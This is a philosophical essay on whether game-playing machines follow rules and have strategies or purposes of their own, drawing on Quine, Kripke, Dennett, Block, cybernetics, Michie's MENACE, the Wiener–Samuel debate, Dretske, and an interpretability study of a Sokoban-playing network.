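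Quine added that a rule guides someone only if that person knows the rule and can state it. No relay machine could meet this condition. A weaker condition keeps only the causal requirement, so that a rule guides behaviour if something that embodies the rule causes the behaviour. A written list or the wiring of a circuit can embody a rule. Whether the rust in the stuck lever embodies the rule "always heads" hardly matters, but the distinction becomes important when quite different mechanisms could produce the same moves.

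Quine was criticising the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers follow one particular grammar without being able to state it. Quine replied that if two grammars allow the same sentences but only one guides a speaker, the difference must show in something the speaker would do besides accepting those sentences. Asking the speaker doesn't help. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. A speaker can't tell us which division is real until we explain what makes a division real, which is what we wanted to find out. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that most people think Chomsky answered this criticism, but King disagrees.

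Quine's demand is easier to meet for a relay machine than for a speaker, because we can open the machine's casing. We still have to say what internal difference we expect to find and why it would matter.

### How many rules fit a record

A game reveals very little of a player's rule. A plan for n rounds that responds only to the opponent's choices has 2ⁿ − 1 entries, and a single game shows n of them. The others could be anything, so the number of plans that fit the record is

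2^(2ⁿ − 1 − n).

This gives the 16 plans mentioned earlier for three rounds, about 67 million for five rounds, and a number with 305 digits for ten. Most of these plans are absurd. One is to copy the opponent until he has played tails, heads, heads, tails, and then play heads for the rest of the game. The record alone does not exclude such plans, though a preference for short descriptions would exclude most of them.

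Playing more games can fill in the missing entries. If a machine never moves at random and we can restart it, 16 games of five rounds are enough to observe its choice after each of the 31 possible histories. We then know its whole plan for five rounds but not what produces it, like someone who has listened to the Danish boys and knows every sentence they would accept. A copier would give those 31 answers, and so would a machine that stays after a win and switches after a loss, as the section on memory proved, or a card with the answers written on it.

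### What counts as a breakdown

In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke drew a stronger claim from the later writings of Ludwig Wittgenstein. He asked what makes it true that a person who says "plus" means addition. She might instead mean an odd function that agrees with addition in every sum she has done so far but gives 5 for larger numbers. Kripke argued that the answers she would give if asked don't settle which she means. People would get some sums wrong and would die before finishing others, so what they would do doesn't always agree with the rule they are supposed to be following.

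Kripke argued that the same problem arises for machines, since wires melt and gears slip. Suppose that a relay in the copier overheats after 200 rounds and jams on heads. On one description, the machine follows the rule "copy the opponent" and breaks down in round 201. On another, it follows the rule "copy for 200 rounds, then play heads" and works perfectly throughout. Both descriptions fit every current and temperature in the machine. Kripke concluded that nothing in the machine itself determines what counts as a breakdown, or therefore which rule it follows, so we have to ask what its designer intended.

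According to the main reply, breakdown is indeed relative to a purpose, but that purpose can be found in the machine's history. An engineer's drawing shows what each part of a circuit is for. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett mentioned systems designed to fail after a certain time, for which failing is part of working properly. So the overheating relay would be either a fault or an intended feature, depending on the machine, and the drawings would show which. In an animal, natural selection can take the place of the designer.

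This reply supplies the missing facts, but they are about what the builder intended rather than the machine as it is now. Two identical copiers could follow different rules because their builders wanted different things. Kripke's original question also applies to the builder, since we can ask what made it true that the builder had one rule in mind and not the other. This is a serious difficulty for a theory of what people mean, but a less pressing one for Shannon's machine, because its designer wrote down what it was supposed to do.

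We can also explain the machine's moves while leaving the question of correctness open. On both descriptions of the overheating copier, the first 200 moves were produced by a relay that held the opponent's last choice, not by a list of answers or a circuit that responds to wins and losses. The mechanism therefore rules out some explanations of the machine's play, even if we can't determine from it what counts as working properly.

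### The program that wanted its queen out

In 1978 Dennett wrote that the designer of a chess program had told him a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description is useful to an opponent, who can gain time by attacking the exposed queen and chasing it. Yet nothing written in the rival program corresponds to this description. The tendency to bring the queen out early resulted from the program's other instructions working together.

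Suppose a chess program scores each position by counting the squares its pieces can reach. The queen can reach more squares than any other piece once it has left its starting position, so moves that bring it out get high scores. The programmer may never have thought about the queen in particular.

Dennett concluded that a system can have a belief or an aim without containing a separate item that explicitly represents it. He thought the same was probably true of people. A person's belief that she should save money, for example, may be a fact about her overall pattern of behaviour, and neuroscientists may never find anything in her brain that corresponds to that belief alone.

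Dennett's example appeared in a review of a book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of operations on symbols in the head. In 1987 Fodor replied that his theory doesn't require a machine to contain a statement of every rule it follows, because a program may be wired to operate in a certain way. The machine must, however, explicitly represent the material it works on, which in chess includes the position and the moves under consideration. On this view, bringing the queen out early is a tendency of the program and not one of its thoughts.

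Both parts of Fodor's distinction apply to the predictor. It never acts on a pattern it has seen only once, but no relay encodes that policy. The policy results from how the circuit compares two entries. Dedicated relays do, however, record the opponent's behaviour in each situation. A defender of explicit rules can therefore agree with Dennett about the policy and still insist that "it expects her to switch" describes a part of the machine.

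The two kinds of tendency also differ in how they can be changed. If a chess program contained the instruction "bring the queen out by move six", a programmer could delete it without affecting the rest of the program's play. The program that counts squares has no such instruction. The programmer could keep its queen at home by changing how it counts, but this would also affect its rooks and bishops. Dennett is right that the opponent can ignore this difference, but anyone who wants to explain the queen's moves, or predict what the program will do after a repair, needs to know about it.

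### Block's look-up machine

The table is an extreme case of a machine whose moves fit a rule that does not operate inside it. For a game of fifty rounds, it needs one entry for each possible sequence of the opponent's earlier choices. The machine's own past moves add no entries because the recorded tosses determine them. The table therefore has 2⁵⁰ − 1 entries, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and a single game uses fifty of them.

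At one bit per entry, such a table would fill about 141 terabytes, which several large hard disks could hold. A computer that worked out a billion entries per second would finish it in 13 days. A table for a hundred rounds would need more than 10³⁰ entries, so nobody could build it.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used a machine of this kind to argue about intelligence. He was attacking the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to give sensible answers in conversation, whatever anyone says to it. His machine contains every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one of them always answers sensibly. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin that way, picks one and types its next line. The argument has four steps:

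1. Only finitely many conversations can take place in an hour, so a team of programmers could in principle list all the sensible ones.
2. A machine with this list would have the capacity to answer sensibly, whatever the questioner typed.
3. Such a machine has no intelligence.
4. Therefore the capacity to answer sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

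A common objection to the first step is that the list would be impossibly long. Block estimated that an hour's conversation could go in about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. But he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and he thought one conceivable counterexample was enough to refute it. We don't need this defence for matching pennies, because people could build the fifty-round table.

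The table stops working after fifty rounds, while the predictor can continue. Block answered a similar objection by pointing out that people can't go on talking forever either. A critic might reply that the predictor would continue forever if its relays never wore out, whereas the table would still run out of entries. Block welcomed this reply because to make it, the critic has to say how the machine works and which of its limits don't count, and so admits that how the machine works inside matters.

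The second step distinguishes Block's machine from a two-way radio. A radio can give sensible answers only because someone at the other end hears the questions. The programmers never hear the questions put to Block's machine, so the capacity to answer is the machine's own. The table also makes its moves without anyone's help, even though somebody wrote its entries.

Block supported the third step, on which most of the argument depends, with cases in which a good performance is misleading. In one, a man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second, and uses each grandmaster's moves against the other. Both games are impressive, but they are no evidence that Jones is intelligent, because he got the method from a comic book. Block thought that his machine echoed its programmers in the same way and had "the intelligence of a toaster".

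But Block added in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident, with no programmers to echo, so being an echo is not the whole explanation. The machine lacks sufficiently rich information processing. Block admitted he couldn't say what this richness consists of, but he didn't think he had to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

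Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to answer sensibly by a method that avoids explosive growth in the resources it needs. Our predictor meets this condition because it needs the same 20 binary digits however long the game lasts, whereas the table doubles in size with each additional round. Block replied that accepting this condition means conceding his main point, since the condition concerns what goes on inside. He also doubted that it was the right condition, because human thinking might only postpone such an explosion.

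### Does the argument apply to strategies?

We can make the same argument about strategies by replacing the conversations with game histories and the sensible answers with the predictor's moves. The first two steps still hold. The third becomes "the table has no strategy", which is much harder to accept than the claim that Block's machine has no intelligence.

Game theory counts the table as a strategy because it is a complete plan. Everyday usage allows this too. A blackjack player may follow a printed chart that lists whether to take another card for each combination of her hand and the dealer's visible card. She may have no idea how anyone worked out the chart, but she surely has a strategy, and it is better than the strategies of most players who decide for themselves.

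Jones also shows that an excellent strategy does not require intelligence. The two grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones either wins one game and loses the other or draws both. His method guarantees him one point out of two against opponents who would normally beat him twice, though it is no evidence of talent at chess.

Jones and the blackjack player chose their methods, whereas the table didn't choose anything. But Shannon's machine didn't choose its wiring either, so if the lack of choice means the table has no strategy, Shannon's machine has none either.

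Block's argument does support a narrower claim, that two machines can make the same moves after every history even though only one of them uses a particular method. The predictor acts on patterns in its records. The table keeps no such records and plays tails because the history so far leads to an entry for tails, so it is wrong to explain that move by saying that the table has detected a pattern.

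If somebody filled in the table by applying Shannon's rule to each history, the rule explains why that entry is there and indirectly guides the table's moves. If the entries came from coin tosses and happened to match the rule throughout, the rule would not explain them. Even for a table of seven entries, enough for three rounds, the chance of such a match is only 1 in 128. For Block, accidental origins made no difference to whether his machine was intelligent. How the table was filled in also makes no difference to which plan it carries out, but it does affect whether Shannon's rule helps explain its moves.

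### Reporting a false result

We can't distinguish two machines by watching games if they would make the same moves after every history, but we can feed them information that no game would produce. For example, a machine that responds to results also seems to respond to its opponent's choices in ordinary play. We can test which it responds to by giving it a false report, in which the result doesn't match the opponent's choice.

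Suppose that the copier and the machine that stays after a win and switches after a loss have both just played heads. The opponent has played tails, so both machines have lost. One wire reports the opponent's choice to the copier, and another reports the result to the other machine. We can tamper with either report:

| Report | Copier plays next | Stay-or-switch machine plays next |
|---|---|---|
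| Everything true | tails | tails |
| False result: "you won" | tails | heads |
| False choice: "the opponent played heads" | heads | tails |

Neither machine moves at random, so one false report is enough to tell them apart, while a million rounds of ordinary play would not be. Quine demanded this kind of evidence, a difference in what the two machines would do under conditions we can arrange and observe.

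The test shows which information a machine depends on, but not everything it does with that information. A third machine might receive only the result, work out from it what the opponent must have played, store that choice in a relay and then copy it. If we give this machine a false report that it has won with heads, it stores heads as the opponent's choice and plays heads again. It therefore reacts to false reports the same way the stay-or-switch machine does. To tell the two apart, we have to set the relay by hand after the result has arrived. The third machine will then play whatever choice we have set, whereas the stay-or-switch machine has no relay for the opponent's choice.

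### Changing what the predictor has recorded

The same method shows what the predictor's records do. In the sample game in the first section, the opponent had won twice in a row with heads before round 5. The record for that situation was "same, same", so the machine played heads. We could stop the game at that point, change the records and let the machine make its move:

| Change before round 5 | Machine's move in round 5 |
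|---|---|
| None | heads |
| Clear the record for this situation | heads or tails, with equal odds |
| Replace the record with "different, different" | tails |
| Change the record for another situation | heads |

We would have to repeat the experiment from the same point to confirm that clearing the record leads to a random move. Ten heads in ten trials would be very unlikely if the machine were choosing at random.

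The last row is as important as the others, because if the move changed no matter which record was altered, the alteration might just have damaged the circuit. Only one of the eight records affects the move in round 5, so we can say that the machine played heads because of what the opponent had done in that situation.

We could also exchange all the records of two predictors. Suppose one has been playing a woman who always switches after a loss, and the other a man who always repeats. After the exchange, each machine plays as if its opponent had the other player's habit. The effect soon wears off, because in each of the four situations that follow a loss, the first new observation makes the record mixed and the second makes it correct. Each machine therefore makes at most four wrong predictions and four guesses in those situations before it has adjusted to its opponent.

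The table has no records to exchange. Changing one of its entries changes its move after one history only. To reproduce the effect of a different record before round 5, we might have to change entries for many later histories as well, and about 70 trillion entries lie on the branches that continue from that point.

We could get a similar effect from the table with a single change. The table has to keep track of the history, and we could replace the stored history with one in which the opponent had behaved differently in the relevant situation. The table would then play as the predictor does after we change its record. But we would have to apply Shannon's rule ourselves to find a suitable history, because the table, unlike the predictor's circuit, does not group the histories that share a record.

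### Steering a network that plays Sokoban

An experimenter who wants to change a relay machine can find the right relays in its wiring diagram. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training, has no such diagram. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had to find the relevant parts of a game-playing network before they could change them.

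The game was Sokoban, in which a player moves around an eight-by-eight grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The network had learned by trial and error and had no separate component for simulating the consequences of its moves. Still, networks of this type solve more levels if they have to wait a few steps before moving, as if they were using the time to plan. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether the network really planned or only behaved as though it did. They counted the network as planning if it formed sequences of future actions and evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and if these sequences influenced its moves.

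Bush and colleagues first looked for the plan. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid. For each layer, they trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from a square's 32 numbers the direction from which the player would next step onto that square, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They used 3,000 games for training and 1,000 for testing. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a gap or another flaw.

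This shows that the network contains information about its future moves, but not that it uses the information. The printer attached to the coin machine in the section on memory produced an accurate record that affected nothing. To test whether the network uses its information, Bush and colleagues changed the numbers and watched what the network did.

They designed 25 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and 25 with a short and a long route for a box. Rotating and reflecting the levels gave 200 of each kind. Left alone, the network took the short way. At the squares along the short way, the experimenters added the pattern of numbers that a probe associated with "never". At the start of the long way, they added the pattern for the direction that led along it. An attempt succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long way. For comparison, they repeated the experiment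 with random patterns of about the same size. The average success rates were as follows:

| Layer changed | Player's path: probe's patterns | Player's path: random patterns | Box's route: probe's patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where random patterns hardly ever worked. In the experiments on the player's path, random patterns succeeded in about 30 per cent of cases on average, but the rates varied widely between the five sets of patterns, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Some random changes must therefore have steered the network quite well, so the comparison is less decisive there than the averages suggest.

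The experimenters marked a direction only at the start of the long way, and the network found the remaining moves itself. When they read its numbers again after four steps, the arrows in their examples showed a new plan along the long way. We would expect this if the plan guided the moves. But much of the effect on the player's path came from blocking the short way. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" patterns, the success rate fell much further for the player's path than for the box's route, though it fell for both. They suggest that the network plans the two differently.

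The network probably doesn't play from a table of stored answers. It formed plans on boards with five or six boxes, although it had trained only on boards with four. When the experimenters added a wall that blocked a planned route, the network worked out another one. It adapted less reliably when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, changing its plan in some levels but keeping to the longer route in others. Bush and colleagues conjecture that it treats some routes as finished and stops searching.

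The evidence is weaker for evaluation, the second part of their definition of planning. It comes mainly from examples in which the network appears to abandon a bad route, and from the effects of giving it extra time. The plans that the probes decoded became more accurate as the network waited for five steps. Some levels had a corridor that an obvious first push would block. The network solved at least half of those with the shortest corridor without waiting, but had to wait three steps to solve at least half of those with the longest. A search that extends a route square by square would produce this pattern, but no experiment altered the network's evaluation of a route to see whether its choice changed.

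The main experiments also tested one network in one game, Sokoban, which suits this method unusually well because each square of the board has its own place in the network. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

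## Whether the machine aims to win, and whose strategy it is

We can know what produces a machine's moves without knowing what the moves are for. A strategy normally serves a goal, and in matching pennies the goal is to win. If a machine has a strategy for winning, something must make winning its goal.

### Exchanging the lamps

Suppose the copier has two lamps, marked "win" and "lose", and an electrician swaps them. The "win" lamp, which used to light when the two choices agreed, now lights when they differ, and a notice explains the new rule to visitors. The copier still plays whatever its opponent played last. Against someone who repeats a choice seven times in ten, it used to win 70 per cent of the rounds and now wins 30. Against someone who strictly alternates, it used to lose every round after the first and now wins them all.

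So the same moves against the same opponent can be a way of winning one day and of losing the next. The copier has no part that responds to the lamps, so it is hard to see how the lamps could have given it an aim.

Some machines do take in results, and for them the electrician can reverse the wire that reports who won. If every machine starts a new game with an empty memory, the exchange has these effects:

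| Machine | What it takes in | Effect on its way of playing |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck lever, coin, tape | nothing about the opponent | none |
| Copier | the opponent's choices | none |
| Table | both players' choices | none |
| Predictor | the opponent's choices and the results | none |
| Stay-or-switch machine | the results | it now plays the opposite of its opponent's last choice |

The predictor's row is correct even though wins and losses define its eight situations, because the exchange only gives each situation another one's label. Rounds that used to count as "won, same, won" now count as "lost, same, lost", and the reverse. Two rounds that shared a record before the exchange still share one, so the machine makes the same predictions and still plays the predicted choice. Against the opponent who repeats seven times in ten, its wins fall from 58 per cent to 42, however long the game lasts.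 If the electrician reverses the wire mid-game, the machine uses the wrong records for a while, but it goes back to matching once each situation has come up about twice.

The stay-or-switch machine keeps its choice after a win and changes it after a loss. Under the old rules it made the same moves as the copier, but under the new rules this method leads it to play the opposite of its opponent's last move. It wins whenever the opponent repeats a move, so its score stays at 70 per cent.

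A person who wanted to win would also change her play if she knew about the exchange. If nobody told her, she would make the same moves as before and would still be trying to win. A machine's failure to respond is therefore weak evidence that it isn't trying to win when, like the copier, it can't receive information about the exchange. The evidence is stronger in the predictor's case, because the predictor receives every new result and keeps losing.

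One could reply that the predictor aims at agreement between the two choices, whatever result the lamps show for it. But as an earlier section explained, almost any behaviour fits some goal, so we would need a reason to choose agreement over other goals.

### Purpose as the correction of error

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow offered such a reason in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

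The essay considers only an object's inputs and outputs. It calls active behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with something else. A roulette wheel has no purpose in this sense, because its makers wanted it to have none. A clock's makers had a purpose, but the clock's movement doesn't lead to any particular final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but people can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo, however, is purposeful in itself.

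The torpedo works by negative feedback, meaning that the gap between its present state and its goal controls what it does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour "teleological" if negative feedback controls it while it is happening. A snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for the snake to correct once it has begun. They also distinguished following from predicting. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to, whereas a cat predicts where the mouse will be and runs there.

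By this standard, the copier has a purpose. It keeps its choice after the two choices agree and changes it after they differ, so from outside it looks like a device for correcting disagreement. The method is behaviouristic, so the copier does not need a part that compares the choices to count as having a purpose. The copier resembles the amoeba, and the predictor resembles the cat. The lever never corrects anything, and the coin is like a roulette wheel with two outcomes.

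On the feedback account, agreement is therefore the copier's goal both before and after the exchange. The copier keeps pursuing agreement after agreement stops counting as a win, just as a torpedo that homes on ships keeps doing so after the two navies sign a truce.

Correcting errors does not guarantee success. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers toward a moving light, overshoots, corrects too strongly and swings further each time until it misses. They compared it with a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as he brings a glass of water to his mouth. The copier has a similar problem with an opponent who strictly alternates, because it corrects every error one round too late and each correction produces the next error.

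### Taylor's objection and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked this account seven years later. *Philosophy of Science* printed his objection in its October 1950 issue, along with Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Rosenblueth and Wiener could find little in their original paper that he had not objected to. They listed his criticisms of their test for purpose, their definition of behaviour, their idea of vagueness, their use of the word "correlation" and their statement that a system may reach a final condition.

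The most damaging objection concerns final conditions. A falling stone comes to rest on the ground, and an unwound clock stops at a definite time. Both end in a definite relation to something else, and anyone determined to call that relation a goal may do so. The 1943 essay admitted that its definition was vague enough to be "operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because it was useful. The phrase "may be interpreted" also leaves the account open to the charge Searle later brought against McCarthy, that the machine only behaves as if it had a purpose.

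Requiring feedback excludes the stone and the clock, since neither corrects its course. But Taylor also pointed out that people pursue things that don't exist. Someone playing against the coin machine may spend an evening looking for a pattern in its moves. There is no pattern, so no signal from it can guide her search, and she can't stand in any relation to it. Her purpose is still clear, most of all to her. Taylor noted that people don't need to watch their own behaviour to know what they are trying to do.

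Rosenblueth and Wiener answered that they had chosen words such as "purpose" for machines mainly to stress that, as objects of scientific study, people do not differ from machines. This defends their method, and is reasonable for engineers who want to compare a torpedo with a hand reaching for a glass. But it doesn't resolve the case of the woman looking for a pattern, because her purpose can't be a relation between her and a pattern that isn't there.

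We could repair the account by saying that she is prepared to correct her guesses if she gets evidence. But then purpose depends on what goes on inside her, which the behaviouristic method left out.

### Purpose as the reason a thing is there

On a different account, a thing's function depends on how it came to exist. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that something has a function if it is there because of an effect it produces. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise it makes is a by-product. A designer's choice explains why a tool is there, and natural selection explains why an organ is. Ruth Millikan developed a similar theory in 1984, in which a thing's function depends on what its ancestors did that led to their being copied.

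The two accounts of purpose often disagree:

| Object | Purpose as feedback | Purpose as the reason it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | none | to show the time |
| Roulette wheel | none | to be unpredictable |
| Lever that has jammed | none | whatever the lever was for before it jammed |
| Copier after the exchange | to agree with its opponent | to win, if its builder meant it to win |

This account handles failure better. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, and a copier built to win still has that purpose when it is losing. The account also allows for goals whose objects don't exist, since somebody may build a machine to find a pattern where there isn't one.

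However, the history may not be definite enough to say which effect was the purpose. The workshop that builds more copies of whichever machines win gave "always heads" a strategy in the biological sense. Copiers could become common there too, if their visitors tend to repeat themselves. Until the electrician came, agreeing with the opponent and lighting the "win" lamp always went together, so the copiers would have become common because they did both. After the exchange, they can't do both in the same round.

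A defender can look at how the workshop selected its machines. If a foreman counted how often the "win" lamp lit, he would have picked different machines had the lamps been swapped, so the copiers were selected for lighting the lamp. If he compared the choices himself, they were selected for matching. The selection method often shows which it was, though not if he did both. But this only tells us what the foreman counted, and nothing inside a copier corresponds to that.

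### Donald Michie's matchboxes

The predictor uses the results of past rounds only to sort its observations. A machine can also use results to become more likely to repeat moves that led to wins. In 1961, the British researcher Donald Michie built such a machine out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) explains the procedure.

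MENACE always moves first. It has 287 boxes, one for each position the first player can face, counting rotations and reflections as the same position. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a move. The operator shakes the box for the current position and tilts it forward. A V-shaped partition at the front catches one bead, whose colour gives the machine's move. The operator leaves the box open until the game is over.

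After a win, the operator adds three extra beads to each open box, of the colour that came out of it. After a draw, the operator adds one. After a defeat, the operator takes away the bead that came out of each box.

The first box starts with four beads of each colour. Boxes for the machine's second, third and fourth moves start with three, two and one. Take the machine's first game, and suppose it makes four moves. The first box offers a corner, a side or the centre, so it holds 12 beads. Say the second box offers four moves, the third five and the fourth three. The chance that MENACE will repeat each move, if it reaches the same position again, then changes as follows:

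| Move | Beads at the start | Chance before | Chance after a defeat | Chance after a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 (4 of each colour) | 33% | 3 in 11, or 27% | 7 in 15, or 47% |
| Second | 12 (3 of each colour) | 25% | 2 in 11, or 18% | 6 in 15, or 40% |
| Third | 10 (2 of each colour) | 20% | 1 in 9, or 11% | 5 in 13, or 38% |
| Fourth | 3 (1 of each colour) | 33% | none | 4 in 6, or 67% |

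Michie arranged the beads this way because a late move is probably more responsible for the result than an early one. A single defeat removes the losing fourth move for good but makes the opening move only slightly less likely.

Michie also had a version of the method programmed for a Pegasus 2 computer, which played both sides at about a game a second. When both sides learned, they came close to expert play after a few hundred games. A learner that faced random moves improved but never became infallible. Michie thought that the rewards and punishments were almost certainly too strong, so that the program drew conclusions too early and never entirely got rid of them.

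If the operator starts treating every defeat as a win and every win as a defeat, MENACE gains beads for moves that lead to defeat, and in time it will play to lose. Unlike the predictor, it responds to the change, because the result determines which moves become more likely.

SEER is closer to MENACE than to the predictor, because its play depends on whether it has been winning. If its circuits derive the winning move from the reported result, reporting its wins as losses and its losses as wins would train it to choose the opposite of its opponent's move.

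MENACE's boxes could be used to learn to lose as easily as to win, so the bead rule sets the goal, and the operator applies that rule from outside. Michie later made the computer program compare each result with a weighted average of earlier ones. A draw then counted as a success if the program had mostly lost before, and as a failure if it had mostly won. He could therefore change even the standard of success without changing the rest of the program.

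### The argument that the strategy belongs to the maker

If the maker supplies both the rule of play and the standard of success, it is tempting to conclude that the strategy is the maker's too:

1. The machine does only what its maker built it to do.
2. What the maker built it to do was the maker's own plan.
3. Therefore the plan is the maker's and not the machine's.

Wiener and Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, disagreed in 1960 about whether such reasoning applies to machines that learn. Samuel had written a program that played checkers (draughts). In the abstract of *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he wrote that it could learn to play better than he did in eight or ten hours of machine time. He gave it the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features of a position that might matter. The list didn't specify how much each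 feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He wrote that the simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and chooses the move with the highest total. Its opponent soon notices how rigid it is. A learning machine pauses periodically to work out which weights would best have separated its wins from its losses, then plays on with those, so tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener concluded that checkers machines, which could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours, showed originality in their tactics and even in the weighting of their strategy.

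Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints extracts in which he says that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He says its apparent intentions are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Anyone who believes otherwise, he wrote, must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as the machine's.

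Wiener had once been closer to this position. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quotes a 1952 paper in which Wiener said that the danger of machines came from human stupidity built into them, not from "an independent will and purpose". Samuel thought Wiener's later fears were largely unjustified.

The two men agreed about how the checkers program worked. Their whole disagreement was over Samuel's word "derived." Samuel planned how the program would improve its weights, but he didn't plan for a particular feature to count three times as much as another, because he didn't know whether that feature should count at all. If the resulting weights still express his intentions, he intended a way of playing that he couldn't have described and that regularly beat him. It is more natural to say that he planned the method of learning but not the weights.

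In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a report for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) describes Samuel's view that programs would one day modify their own rules, and even how they modified them, but only after somebody had shown them how to proceed. Samuel attributed his program's victories to memory, accuracy and speed, and not to any technique that people couldn't know. Both claims are plausible, but they concern where the program's abilities came from rather than whose strategy it is. A pupil can learn everything from a teacher, including how to keep learning, without her later decisions being the teacher's.

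Some of Samuel's contemporaries accepted the alternative he thought absurd. Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, held that a man is no more or less determinate than a computer. In their view, his genes program him at birth, and the rest depends on what he makes of his experience. This comparison weakens Samuel's appeal to the human will, but it doesn't refute the argument from the maker, because nobody planned the man's genes. A person whose parents had planned every detail of her upbringing would be a closer parallel to the machine.

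Wiener's examples also count against the idea that a machine's aims are simply its maker's. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner wanted a profit, but the factory filled his warehouses with bottles that nobody would buy, and he went bankrupt. Samuel could say that the factory followed the intention the owner specified, but that intention differs from the owner's real aim, and only the specified one controls the machinery.

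The argument's conclusion also doesn't follow, because a plan can belong to someone who didn't devise it. A chess player may use an opening that her coach prepared entirely, and it is still her strategy because she has adopted it as a means of winning and would drop it if it kept losing. Neither the copier nor the predictor meets this condition, and the predictor would go on matching however often it lost. MENACE does drop moves that keep losing, although the operator decides what counts as a loss.

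The argument works well for the lever, the tape and the copier, whose whole way of playing comes from somebody else. It gets weaker the more a machine's way of playing comes from its own past games.

### Dretske on a machine's own reasons

The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave an account of when an internal state gives a system a reason of its own. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When someone presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause, which explains why the bell rings now, while the electrician's work is the structuring cause, which explains why pressing that button rings a bell rather than opening the garage.

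A thermostat contains a metal strip whose shape indicates the temperature, and the strip switches on the heating. The link between shape and temperature helps explain why the strip controls the heating, but only because an engineer knew about that link and wired the strip accordingly, so the reason for the arrangement is the engineer's.

Learning can connect an internal state to behavior, as an engineer does when building a machine. A young bird eats a brightly patterned butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards leaves such butterflies alone. The brain state that indicates the pattern used to lead the bird to eat, and now leads it to turn away. The structuring cause is the connection between the pattern and sickness in the bird's own experience. In Dretske's view, the state now represents something for the bird, and what it represents explains what the bird does. He did not extend this to instincts,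 because selection among the bird's ancestors, not the bird's own learning, explains why an instinct works as it does.

The copier fails Dretske's test for the same reason as the thermostat. Its internal state indicates the opponent's last choice and controls the next move, but only because somebody wired it to. The lever has no state that indicates anything about the opponent, and whoever wrote the table chose the move that follows each history.

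Whether the predictor passes the test depends on which of its states we examine. If we examine a record, the predictor fails, because "different, different" makes it predict a switch both when it is new and after a thousand games. Experience changes the record but not how the machine responds to it, just as the weather changes the shape of the thermostat's strip but not how the thermostat responds to that shape.

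But the relays that hold the present situation are separate from the record, and the machine's own experience gave them control over its choice. In the sample game from the first section, the situation "won, same, won" at first had no influence on that choice, but by round 5 it made the machine play heads. So it is fair to say that the predictor learned something for itself.

The machine has learned about its opponent, but it hasn't learned why to use that knowledge. Shannon chose to have the machine use it to match her. In Dretske's theory, learning depends on reward, and an animal's wants help to determine what counts as a reward. The bird stopped eating the butterflies because eating them had made it sick. The predictor's situation relays, however, gain control after two repeats whether the machine won or lost those rounds, and in the sample game it lost both.

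MENACE does better on this point. The open box indicates the position, and its beads favour the centre because playing there has led to wins. With MENACE, a person has to find the box that matches the board, but the Pegasus program did this itself. Luck is a more serious difficulty, because a bad move gains three beads if the opponent then blunders. A box may therefore come to favour a move for reasons unrelated to the merits of the position. By Dretske's standard, Michie's program had no good reason to make the moves it adopted through premature conclusions, even though it acquired them in the same way as the sound ones.

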